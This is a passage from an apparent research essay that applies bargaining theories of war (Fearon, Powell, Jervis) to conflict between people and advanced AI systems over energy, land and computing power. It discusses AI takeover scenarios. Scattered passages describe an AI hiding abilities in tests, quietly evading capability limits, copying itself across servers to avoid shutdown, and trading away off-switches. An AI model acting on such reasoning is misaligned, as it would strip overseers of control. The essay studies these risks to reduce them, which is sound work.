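Yudkowsky replies that an AI system would still lose something by leaving a gap in its shell, even if the loss is small. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it. An AI system that gives people no weight would gain nothing from the gap, so it would close the gap.

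Yudkowsky's analogy is a little unfair, because people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Most billionaires would feel the difference between refusing to give someone $77 and taking someone's last $77. But an AI system would act on that difference only if it gave some weight to people or to what belongs to them, so his argument still applies to a system that gives them none.

He goes further and argues that the size of the Solar System hardly matters, since an AI that cared about people could keep them alive on 800 GW. That is right if the AI cares a lot or not at all. But if it cares only slightly, size does matter, because 800 GW is a smaller share of the energy available in a larger Solar System, so the AI would need to care less to spare people.

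### Whether a stronger AI would have less reason to do harm

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes giving AI systems legal rights. In the discussion beneath the essay, he argues that people would become safer in one respect as AI grew stronger, because AI would have less reason to harm them, even though it could do so more easily. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever get in the way of anyone's plans in a modern city. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Similarly, people who no longer controlled much would no longer be an obstacle to AI systems.

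Barnett raises the objection that people destroy wild animals they don't regard as a threat when they clear forests for land. He gives three reasons why people would fare better than animals: they can negotiate and make agreements, they might enhance their own abilities to keep up, and AI systems might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents because each system could one day be the weaker one. But such a norm could protect AI systems and leave people out.

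His argument works against fear, which Hobbes called diffidence, but is much weaker against gain as a motive for conflict. A system that no longer worried about people could still want the land they lived on. Yudkowsky's example of Europeans and Native Americans illustrates how a stronger party can profit more from taking land than from trading with the people on it. Steven Byrnes, who debated Barnett in the comments on the essay, similarly says that AI systems indifferent to people could all benefit by agreeing to wipe them out and divide their property, and that this would become less risky for them over time.

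One inequality brings the two arguments together. Measure everything as a share of what the AI system could hope to achieve. It has reason to take the Earth's sunlight if

g + o > c + w

where g is the value of the energy, o is the value of getting people out of the way, c is the expected cost of taking it, including any resistance, and w is the value the system places on people keeping it. Barnett argues that o shrinks towards zero. Yudkowsky has in mind a system for which c and w are zero too, so any positive g is enough.

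A very slight concern for people could be enough to save the Earth. If the system has the Sun's whole output at its disposal, g is 4.5 parts in ten billion. If w is one part in a billion, the system leaves the sunlight that reaches Earth alone, even if people are helpless. If w is one part in ten billion, it takes that light unless resistance would make up the difference. The concern has to be for people living on Earth more or less as they do now, because a system that merely wanted some humans to exist could keep a few thousand in a sealed habitat and use the rest of the planet.

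### Why the nearest resources come first

An AI system could not use the whole Sun until it had built an industry that could reach it. Its servers, power supply and chip factories would be on Earth, and it would need energy and materials from Earth to build anything in space. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The next star is about 4.25 light-years away.

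Sparing people would take a much larger share of such a system's energy at the beginning than later. The table compares the 800 GW that human bodies use with the energy a system might have at each stage. It excludes the extra energy needed to grow food, so it understates the share needed to support people.

| Energy within reach | Watts | Share equal to 800 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All the electricity people used in 2025, averaged over the year | 3.3 × 10¹² | About a quarter |
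| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 5 parts in a million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | About 2 parts in a quadrillion |

Leaving resources to people would also delay an AI system's growth. Suppose the system's industry doubles in size every year. If it leaves half of the Earth's available energy to people and so starts at half the size, it will stay a year behind until it is using all of the Sun's energy. A patient system might not mind losing one year in a billion, but a system racing other AI systems might expect a year's delay to lose it everything.

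If an AI system cared about people only enough to give up a billionth of its resources for them, that concern would not protect them at an early stage. The system would still have reason not to take their resources, because it would depend on human workers and people could do it serious damage. The most dangerous period could come later, when people can no longer resist but the Earth is still a large part of what the system can reach. Only once the system had reached the abundant resources beyond Earth could it spare people by giving up a tiny share of what it had.

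### Losing resources without a fight

An AI system that can earn money can buy the resources people need instead of seizing them. Mohseni points out that a system able to outbid people for land, energy and materials would leave them with less, even without a war.

Suppose a town has 100 megawatt-hours of electricity a day and its residents spend $10,000 a day on it, or $100 per megawatt-hour. An AI system arrives with $90,000 a day to spend on electricity. If both sides spend their whole budgets, the price rises to $1,000 and the residents can afford only 10 megawatt-hours. Even if their budget doubles because the AI system has made the town richer, they get only about 18. If their water pumps and refrigerators need 30, they can't keep them all running, even though nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract.

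If the town doubles its generation to 200 megawatt-hours, however, the richer residents can buy about 36, enough for the pumps and refrigerators. Whether being outbid hurts people therefore depends on how fast supply grows relative to the AI system's budget, and a system with an insatiable goal would spend whatever it earned. Where supply is fixed, as with land, the amount people can buy depends on their share of total spending, so they can be priced out even as they grow richer.

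In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it makes economic sense to leave some tasks to a less able worker when the abler one has something more valuable to do. It also depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of computing power. But AI and people both need energy. Smith worries that if anyone could turn more energy directly into more computing power, it could become profitable to starve people to run more AI.

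Smith's precedents include the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and sometimes leaves households short, and India in the late 1800s, where historians think that growing crops for sale elsewhere worsened a famine that killed millions. Motor vehicles replaced horses even though horse feed was getting cheaper, because urban land for stables and the human labor of looking after horses had become too expensive.

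Smith doubts that AI will price people out of food. Turning energy into computing power is very difficult, and the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, so chips may remain the bottleneck. He also expects governments to step in with taxes or limits on AI's use of resources. Those measures would protect people only while people control their governments, and Smith assumes throughout that people own the AI systems and collect the profits. He lists AI systems demanding ownership of themselves as a separate worry. When he reposted the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he added a preface saying that AI using up the land and energy was a greater economic danger than AI taking everyone's jobs. He now wants laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use, though not necessarily the hard cap proposed by the American senator Bernie Sanders.

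## Why some disputes over resources end in fighting

Premise 4 is that people and AI systems would fail to make and keep a deal that both prefer to fighting. Why they would fail is a puzzle that political scientists also face with states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when they know beforehand that fighting is costly. Both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division the war produces. The lack of a world government to stop them does not explain why they didn't strike that bargain first, and neither does each side's expectation of gaining more than it loses.

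### The bargaining range

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models two states in dispute over territory, but the model works the same way for electricity. Suppose that an AI system and a city both claim a power supply worth 1. If they fight, the AI system wins the whole supply with probability p, the city wins it otherwise, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. The AI system expects p(1 − d) from a fight, so it will accept any share at least that large. The city expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will let the AI system have any share up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

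If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with any deal that gives the AI system between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein's preprint misprints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the other side's expected gain from war.)

The bargaining range is always as wide as d, the share that fighting would destroy, so some deal exists whenever fighting would destroy anything, though it may not be a fair one. If the AI system's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range for its share moves to between 0.72 and 0.92. The city would keep between 8 and 28 percent of its electricity and still do better than by fighting.

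In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon measures a side's losses from fighting relative to how much it values the prize, so a side that cares little about the prize has high losses by this measure even if it would suffer little damage. An AI system with an insatiable goal and plenty of backup copies might have very low losses by the same measure. It would demand a larger share, but as long as its losses were above zero, there would still be splits that both sides preferred to fighting.

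Powell points out that if both sides know the odds, the threatened side prefers a concession to a war, however large the concession has to be. Suppose the AI system now has only 0.1 of the electricity but could expect 0.4 from a fight. The city can raise the system's share to 0.4 and keep 0.6, or it can fight and expect 0.4. The AI system would do equally well from the concession or a war, so the city gets the whole benefit of avoiding the damage a war would cause.

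Scarcity does not change this reasoning. If a drought halves the output of the city's dams from 100 megawatt-hours a day to 50, the AI system's acceptable share falls from 40–60 megawatt-hours to 20–30. Both sides are poorer but still prefer a deal. The economists Baliga and Sjöström likewise conclude in *Causes of War* (2024) that neither the distribution of resources nor the balance of power can by itself explain a war.

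The model assumes that whoever decides to fight also suffers the damage. Fearon leaves out leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer it, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. A mayor who felt only a tenth of the damage would act as if war destroyed 2 percent of the supply instead of 20, and the most the mayor would give up to avoid war would fall from 60 percent to 51. Goldstein adds that politicians might attack AI systems to distract voters who had lost their jobs to them. Some scholars explain Argentina's part in the Falklands war of 1982 as a distraction of this kind.

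### When both sides expect to win

When two sides disagree about their relative strength, there may be no division that both prefer to fighting. If the AI system and the city each put their own chance of winning at 0.7, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a fight. Together they expect 1.12, but there is only 1 to divide. In general, no deal exists when the sum of the two estimates, multiplied by (1 − d), exceeds 1.

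How much overconfidence it takes depends on how destructive the war would be:

| Share of the resource that war would destroy | Highest total of the two estimates that still allows a deal | The same limit if both sides are equally confident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 | 53 percent each |
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 62.5 percent each |
| 50 percent | 2 | 100 percent each |

The less a war would destroy, the less optimism it takes to rule out a deal. If fighting would destroy half the prize, there is still a split both sides would accept, even if each is certain it would win. If fighting would destroy only a twentieth, there may be no such split when each side is even a little too optimistic. An AI system that fought by taking over computers rather than destroying them might expect to do very little damage to what it wanted, which would make a deal easier to rule out.

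Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90 percent, the two estimates add up to 140 percent, and no deal could satisfy both sides unless they expected the war to destroy more than about 29 percent of what they were contesting. Japan had better spies and knew how far recent reforms had improved its army. It repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians refused to make real concessions because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

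It is harder to explain why the two sides did not share what they knew. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it. But each side also wants a better deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It also has a reason to hide its plans, because the other side could prepare for them. Announcing that their army was good would not have helped the Japanese, because the Russians had no reason to believe them.

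War can follow even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose the AI system is either strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. The city can't tell which and thinks the two equally likely. War would destroy a tenth of the supply, so a strong system will accept no less than 0.63 of the supply and a weak one no less than 0.27. If the city offers 0.63, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.37. If it offers 0.27, a weak system accepts and the city keeps 0.73, while a strong system fights and the city can expect 0.27. The average is 0.5, so the city does better with the lower offer, despite the 50% chance of war.

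A mediator couldn't solve this problem. Any scheme that guaranteed peace would have to give strong and weak systems the same share, since a weak one would otherwise claim to be strong. But a strong system insists on 0.63 and the city expects 0.45 from fighting, which together exceed the whole. Baliga and Sjöström report the general result that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when each side alone knows its own strength. If the sides know each other's strength but not how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, and both will accept. This suggests that measuring what an AI system can do is more important than finding out how much it would mind a fight.

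Ignorance can't be the whole explanation for war, however. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength, so something else must keep them from settling. And many disputes that involve uncertainty end peacefully. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Uncertainty between people and AI systems would therefore not be enough to show that they were likely to fight.

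### Would people and AI systems disagree about who would win?

Goldstein argues that disputes between humans and advanced AI are unusually likely to end in fighting. Much of his case is about how hard it is to measure AI. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and researchers have found systematic flaws in the tests. Researchers also have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, and a system that behaves predictably in a test may do something surprising elsewhere.

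Nobody has fought a war against an AI system before, so there are also no past campaigns to learn from. In such a war, the two sides might fight over information or parts of the internet instead of territory. Biological weapons might be useless against servers, and an AI system might make decisions faster than people could follow.

These are reasons for uncertainty, which is different from disagreement. Two sides with no idea who would win might both put their chances at 50%, and then there is a deal they both prefer to war. Goldstein recognizes this and suggests why the two sides might disagree. An AI system might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and bluffing might work better than usual because an AI system's strength is so hard to check. People might also be overconfident. Someone who thinks that AI can never be more than a docile servant will put the chance of human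 victory at 100%. If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, no deal would then satisfy both that person and an AI system that puts its own chance of winning above 25%.

Human overconfidence is the most plausible of these reasons, but it fits badly with the rest of Goldstein's analysis. He assumes both sides act more or less rationally, and says war might come even if both play their best strategy. By Fearon's strict standard, a rational party would not dismiss its opponent's chances without evidence, or keep to its own estimate after learning that an equally rational opponent disagreed. Goldstein may well be right about how people would behave, but if officials don't take AI seriously, publishing more test results will help only if those officials read them.

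Better measurement could still help a lot without being precise. In the example in which each side put its chances at 0.7, lowering both estimates to 0.6 would make a deal possible. Each side would then expect 0.48 from a fight, so the two could agree on any share between 0.48 and 0.52. Goldstein recommends tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that involve AI. Publishing the results would inform the AI system as well as the people.

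There are limits to how much each side can learn about the other. An AI system might hide an ability during a test. People also have secrets, such as how they would cut the power to a data centre, and publishing these plans would help the system get round them. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing might also know much more about people than they know about it, as the Japanese knew more about the Russians in 1904 than the Russians knew about them.

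Training on human writing could narrow the disagreement by teaching AI systems to weigh evidence as people do, which is why Goldstein suggests designing them to reason in similar ways. But people tend to be overconfident about wars, and AI systems might learn that too. If each side overestimates its own chances of winning, a deal is harder to reach than if both judge them accurately.

### Choosing a deal and limiting a war

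Even when both sides agree on the odds, they still have to choose one deal from the range. Each might try to get its best deal by committing itself first. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and both sides bind themselves to take no less than 0.6, they end up fighting, even though both would have preferred any deal in the range to war. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, each attempt to make a binding demand succeeds with probability q, so if both sides try, war breaks out with probability q², which is 9 percent if q is 0.3.

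AI systems might be able to make more sophisticated commitments than people can. The 2026 essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes systems that could show each other their rules for bargaining. For example, a system might commit to accept no less than half, and to demand everything if it could prove that the other side would give in. Because such rules can depend on what the other side has committed to, they could help the two systems avoid making incompatible demands, but they could also lock those demands in. The essay is about bargaining between AI systems, and people would find it much harder to prove what they had committed to.

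The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people often solve such problems without talking by using focal points, which are options that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. If several players can win a prize by all picking the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. Schelling thought that focal points also limit wars. An army may stop at a river or a coastline, or not use gas or nuclear weapons, because each side recognises the limit and expects the other to respect it.

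Goldstein models the choice between total and limited war as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AI system's payoff and the second is the city's.

| | City fights a total war | City fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
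| **AI system fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best if both hold back. But if the AI system expects the city to wage total war, it does better by doing the same, because it then gets 0.1 instead of nothing. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. A focal point can give both sides that confidence.

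Goldstein fears that the usual focal points would be missing. Armies spare civilians partly because they want the enemy to spare theirs, but there may be no AI civilians, since any copy of a general-purpose system could join the fighting. AI systems may also have no cities or farmland to protect. Their data centres may be in human cities, so people could not attack the systems without endangering other humans. Tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires a way to tell what counts as the same treatment.

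An AI system trained on human writing has probably learned which limits people regard as important. It has read about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons many times, and it may well guess that a player asked for a positive number will pick 1. We can only guess whether it would rely on such knowledge in a conflict, but Goldstein treats people and AI systems as more alien to each other than today's training methods suggest. Even a system that knows people want to protect their cities still needs a reason to spare them, and people need to be able to spare something the system values in return.

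Humans and AI systems may have more to exchange than Goldstein allows. An AI system can't destroy a city that contains its data centre without risking its own hardware, and both sides need the electricity grid. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that each side publish a "price list" for attacks. For AI, the list might match each human city with a cluster of computers. Goldstein also suggests separating military AI systems from civilian ones, or giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, which would give the two sides a border to stop at. Giving up territory would be a very large concession to make for a focal point, and it would help only if the systems cared about the territory.

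Missing focal points do not clearly make war more likely to start, because the fear that a war would get out of hand is a reason to settle. In Goldstein's payoffs, an even fight leaves each side with 0.4 if it destroys a fifth of the prize and 0.1 if it destroys four-fifths. The bargaining range therefore runs from 0.4 to 0.6 when both sides expect a limited war, and from 0.1 to 0.9 when they expect a total war. In the total war case, some range would remain even if each side were certain of winning.

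But a wider range of acceptable settlements also leaves more to bargain over. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of binding demands, war can become more likely when it would be more damaging, because an opponent who fears war will concede more to whoever commits first. Powell also regards stag hunts as a weak explanation of war, since without more detail they do not explain why two sides would end up with the outcome that is worse for both. Goldstein's account of focal points adds some of that detail, but mainly for wars that have already begun, where it helps explain how a small clash over a power line could grow into a much worse conflict.

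### Indivisible goods and the cost of guarding

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because the parties can't divide the prize. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to war between France and Prussia in 1870. He doubts that such cases are common, because the losing side can take money or a concession on something else, as France did when it sold Louisiana to the United States. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

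Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also harms both sides. Both would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, so two evenly matched sides would do better to toss a coin. But the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, so the obstacle to a deal is a commitment problem.

Electricity, land and computing power are easy to divide, but dividing them may not settle a dispute when one side needs a minimum amount. Suppose the city's water pumps need at least 30 megawatt-hours a day to work at all, and the supply has fallen to 40. If the city and the AI system fought, each would have an even chance of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the supply, leaving 32 for the winner. The AI system would get 16 on average by fighting, so it will leave the city at most 24, which is too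 little to run the pumps. Fighting gives the city an even chance of 32, which is enough, so no division of the electricity satisfies both sides. They could toss a coin for all 40, but residents who lost the toss would have no water and little reason to accept the result. Scarcity can cause a fight in this way, though only when the supply is close to what people need to survive and they have nothing else to offer.

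Powell also describes how war can become attractive even when both sides know everything and the prize is divisible. Peace uses up resources if each side has to guard against the other forever. Suppose that the AI system and the city each have to spend 12 percent of the resource on defence every year, and that a war would destroy 20 percent for good but leave the winner with no one to guard against. Peace then leaves 76 percent to share. Each side expects 40 percent from an even fight, so a deal acceptable to both would need at least 80 percent. They could agree to cut their defences, but each would have to trust the other to do so. If people can secure their power grids and monitor AI systems cheaply, they have less reason to seek a final victory over those systems.

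### The record of wars over oil

Oil is the best-studied case of conflict over a resource, because states need it and it lies in known places. In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) measured how far oilfields lie from the borders between pairs of countries and compared those distances with the conflicts that broke out after the Second World War. Their theory predicts more conflict when at least one country has oil, when the oil is close to the border, and, if both have oil, when one country's is closer to the border than the other's. They found that the location of oil was an important predictor of conflict. In a shorter account, *Asymmetric oil*, they report that, compared with pairs in which neither country has oil, conflict is three to four times as likely when only one country has oil and it lies near their shared border.

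That is a large effect, and it is harder to dismiss than a simple correlation between oil and war because states do not choose where their oil lies. Caselli and his colleagues show where resources make fighting more likely, but this does not mean that most disputes over resources end in fighting. If a pair of neighbours without oil had a 1 percent chance of conflict in a given year, a pair with oil on one side of the border would have a 3 or 4 percent chance, and would stay at peace in at least 96 years out of 100.

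The political scientist Emily Meierding goes further in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), arguing that states do not start major wars to get oil. She reviews a century of conflicts, including several commonly called oil wars, such as the war between Iran and Iraq, and finds that states have at most sparred over oil on a small scale. An invader may damage the oilfields, face resistance from local people, provoke other states into retaliating, and scare off the foreign companies it needs to produce the oil. Her conclusion is compatible with the statistics if oil near a border mostly causes minor clashes.

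*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) uses a mathematical theory, not a study of past wars, to explain when growing scarcity would lead to war. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. Suppose the supply of a fuel falls by half. If buyers can easily switch to something else, the price might rise by 40 percent, and the remaining fuel would be worth less in total than before. If they can't do without it, the price might quadruple, and the remaining fuel would be worth twice as much. In the second case, the total value of the fuel rises as it runs out, so the incentive to seize it grows and war may become inevitable.

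Acemoglu and colleagues also find that ordinary markets can make war more likely. A company that sells oil at the going price ignores how using up the supply brings war closer. A government that controls its country's oil can sometimes prevent a war by slowing down extraction. But because neither side can make binding promises, the same policy can also provoke a war that would not have happened under the market.

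Elasticity should matter for AI too, because it depends on what buyers need, whoever they are. An AI system needs electricity as people need food and water. Copper has substitutes, so a copper shortage should be less dangerous. The theory applies best to resources that run out, such as fossil fuels. A solar farm produces about the same amount each year, so selling its output today doesn't make tomorrow's supply scarcer.

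The finding about borders applies to AI only by analogy. Oil near a border is tempting because a neighbour can reach it easily. Distance may matter little to an AI system, so the nearest equivalent to such oil might be any resource that the system could seize through a computer network, such as a poorly secured data centre or the controls of a power station. People own almost all of these resources today and AI systems own none, which resembles the unequal case that Caselli and his colleagues found most dangerous. If the analogy holds, better computer security would make conflict less likely, as a greater distance between oil and the border does.

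Meierding's reasons for restraint would apply less well to AI systems. An AI system that attacked a power station to seize it could still damage it. But the system might not need foreign investors, and with capable robots it would not need local people to run the station. Her evidence is more reassuring the more an AI system depends on people to use what it takes.

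## How a shift in power can cause an attack

People and an AI system could agree on who would win a fight today and still fail to make a deal, because both expect the odds to change. The side that expects to grow weaker may attack while its chances are good, even if it already has everything it needs. This is the most calculated form of the distrust that Hobbes called diffidence.

### A two-period example

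Suppose people and an AI system share a resource that is worth 1 this decade and 1 again next decade. Each decade, they can divide it peacefully or fight. A war would destroy 0.2 of the resource in each decade, and the winner would keep the rest in both. People have a 0.8 chance of winning now but only a 0.2 chance next decade, because the AI system is improving.

If people attack now, they expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a decade, or 1.28 over the two decades. The most the AI system can offer them to keep the peace this decade is the whole resource, which is worth 1. Next decade, people could expect only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from a war, so an AI system that set the terms would offer them 0.16 and they would accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to them, so they attack. They would do the same if their initial chance of winning were anything above 0.725. If it were 0.7, for example, war would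 be worth 1.12 and peace would hold.

The AI system would prefer to prevent this war, from which it expects only 0.32. If it could bind itself to leave people 0.3 next decade instead of 0.16, peace would be worth 1.3 to them and they would not attack. The AI system would get the remaining 0.7, more than twice what it expects from war. But next decade it would have no reason to keep its promise, because people would be too weak to punish it for breaking it. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) lists this kind of time inconsistency among the mechanisms that can lead fully rational parties into a destructive conflict.

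People have a similar commitment problem, as Fearon points out about declining states. If they could bind themselves to fight next decade unless they got a 0.3 share, the AI system would do better to give them that share, because it would keep 0.7 instead of the 0.64 it could expect from fighting. People would then have no need to attack now. But when the time came, carrying out the threat would leave them worse off than accepting 0.16 or slightly more.

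People in the example attack because they fear the peace terms they would have to accept next decade, even though nobody expects the AI system to attack then. Fearon thinks the usual account of preventive war is wrong to assume that the attacker fears a later attack, and he cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more oil would have given it leverage over a country that relied on oil. A government might likewise attack an AI system that it expected to remain entirely peaceful.

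A longer future gives people more reason to fight, even though patience often helps people to cooperate. When people's chance of winning was 0.7 in the first decade and 0.2 in the second, peace held. If a third decade is added and their chance stays at 0.2, war is worth 3 × 0.56 = 1.68 to them, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.32. The AI system can make a large concession only once, but people would be worse off for being weak in every later decade.

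### Sudden and gradual shifts

The speed of the shift also matters. Powell shows that war follows when the change in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what both sides together save by avoiding war. In his version of the model, the declining side makes the offers. If both sides are patient and war destroys a fifth of the resource, no deal is possible once the declining side's chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points in a single period.

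Extending the example to four decades shows why. People's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, either all at once after the first decade or in three steps of 0.2. Attacking at the start is worth 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 to them. The table shows the most they could get from peace, depending on who makes the offers after the first decade.

| | AI system makes the offers | People make the offers |
|---|---|---|
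| Sudden fall | 1.48 | 2.08 |
| Fall in three steps | 2.44 | 3.04 |

People do better from peace than from war only if their power falls gradually and they make the offers. A gradual fall helps because people still have some strength in the second and third decades, so the AI system must still give them a decent share. If the AI system makes the offers, a gradual fall is not quite enough to prevent war, though it would be if war destroyed 0.3 of the resource instead of 0.2. Slowing AI down would therefore make an attack less likely but would not guarantee peace.

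### Why AI's strength might grow quickly

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to become more likely to win a war. First, language models have become predictably more accurate with each tenfold increase in data or computing power, and companies have a financial incentive to keep buying more of both. Second, he cites experiments from 2022 in which models suddenly became able to do tasks that smaller models could not do at all. Third, AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next.

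He regards the jumps as especially dangerous, because gradual shifts leave room for bargaining. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that a fast shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies, build up its own strength or reach an understanding with its rival. He adds that the motive for a preventive attack is much weaker if the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leader.

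None of this evidence measures anyone's chance of winning a war. A model can become far better at mathematics while people still control its power supply, and people can use other AI systems to strengthen their defences. But a modest improvement in robots might change the odds of a war a lot if it let an AI system run its power stations without people. A jump in capability that nobody foresaw could not cause a preventive attack, because the attack would have to come first. For such an attack to happen, people must expect jumps in general and fear the next one.

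A more basic difference from the rivalries between states that the theory describes is that people build the AI systems whose growth they might fear, and they can stop. Germany before 1914 could not stop Russia's growth without a war. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep their current terms, and they do so whenever the later terms would be worse for them. Halting gives up whatever both sides could have gained from better AI, but that loss is much smaller than the loss from a war.

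A binding promise about later terms would remove that loss too. Mohseni thinks such a promise would work best if made while people still had leverage, since one negotiated later would reflect the AI system's greater strength. The promise would also have to bind a system that might one day outwit its enforcers. People would also go ahead without a promise if they believed the AI system cared enough about them.

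His model of halting treats people as a single party, which makes stopping look easier than it is. A company that stops alone lets its competitors get ahead, and a government may be unwilling to stop alone if it fears other governments more than AI. If people can't halt the growth by agreement, attacking someone's data centres becomes more tempting.

Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. In the two-decade example, a limit that kept people's later chance of winning at 0.35 or above would prevent the attack. The AI system might accept such a limit. Fearon observes that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. The European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. But the limit has to last. If the system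 could quietly evade it in the next decade, people would again have a reason to attack now.

### Deals that change who is stronger

A shift in power can also come from the bargain itself, when the two sides are bargaining over a source of strength. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

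Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders and so gave them the means to come back. Their numbers can also be applied to computing power. Suppose an AI system holds a tenth of the world's computing power, its chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI system's chance of winning is 0.54, so it expects 0.44 from a war, far more than the 0.1 it has. People expect 0.36 from a war, so they would give up as much as 0.64 to avoid one. But with 0.64 of the computing power, the AI system would have about a 0.76 chance of winning and could expect about 0.66 from attacking, which is more than it would then hold. It would stay peaceful only with two-thirds or more, which is more than people will concede, so war starts at once.

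People can avoid this problem by making small concessions over time, if the AI system can at least promise to stay peaceful until the next one or needs time to turn new chips into strength. This works in Baliga and Sjöström's model as long as each concession adds only a little to the AI system's strength. If both sides value each period 10 percent less than the one before, people avoid war but eventually lose most of what they had. Under the model's formula, the AI system's share rises from 0.1 to 0.19 after one period and 0.46 after five, and eventually reaches about 0.82.

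Goldstein identifies two things people and AI systems might bargain over that would shift power between them. One is a right for AI systems to improve themselves. People would want to limit this right because self-improvement would shift power, but any compromise that allowed some self-improvement would still allow some shift. The other is an off-switch. An AI system that accepted one would become weaker, and would then have to trust people not to use the switch to extract further concessions.

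Civil wars pose a similar difficulty. Two countries can make peace and keep their armies, but rebels who settle with a government usually have to disarm, which leaves them unable to defend themselves against it. AI systems run on machines inside human countries, so their position is more like the rebels'. Baliga and Sjöström mention constitutional protections for minorities, enforced by independent courts, as a partial remedy in democracies, though a later government can overturn these protections.

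Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement and expects one over off-switches to be unusually difficult. He may be too pessimistic, at least about off-switches. Fearon notes that this kind of war happens only if even the smallest possible concession would cause a sudden jump in strength, and people could divide control of an off-switch quite finely. They could install separate switches in a hundred data centres, require a court's consent to use them, or build in a delay, each of which would change the balance a little. Self-improvement is harder to divide because nobody can be sure beforehand how much stronger a permitted improvement will make the system.

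### The security dilemma

In the examples above, each side knows exactly what the other wants, but fear can also come from uncertainty about the other side's aims. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. The other side responds in kind, and both can end up in more danger than before, even though both wanted only safety.

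Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, if walls are more effective than cannon and are clearly defensive, both sides can build them without alarming each other.

Both conditions could be unfavourable between people and AI systems. Suppose an AI system copies itself to servers in another country so that a fire or a technician can't destroy it. The copies would also make it very hard to stop if it attacked, so people who discovered them might reasonably fear that it was planning to. People might then install remote shutdown switches in every data centre as a precaution. To the AI system, the switches would look the same as preparations to destroy it.

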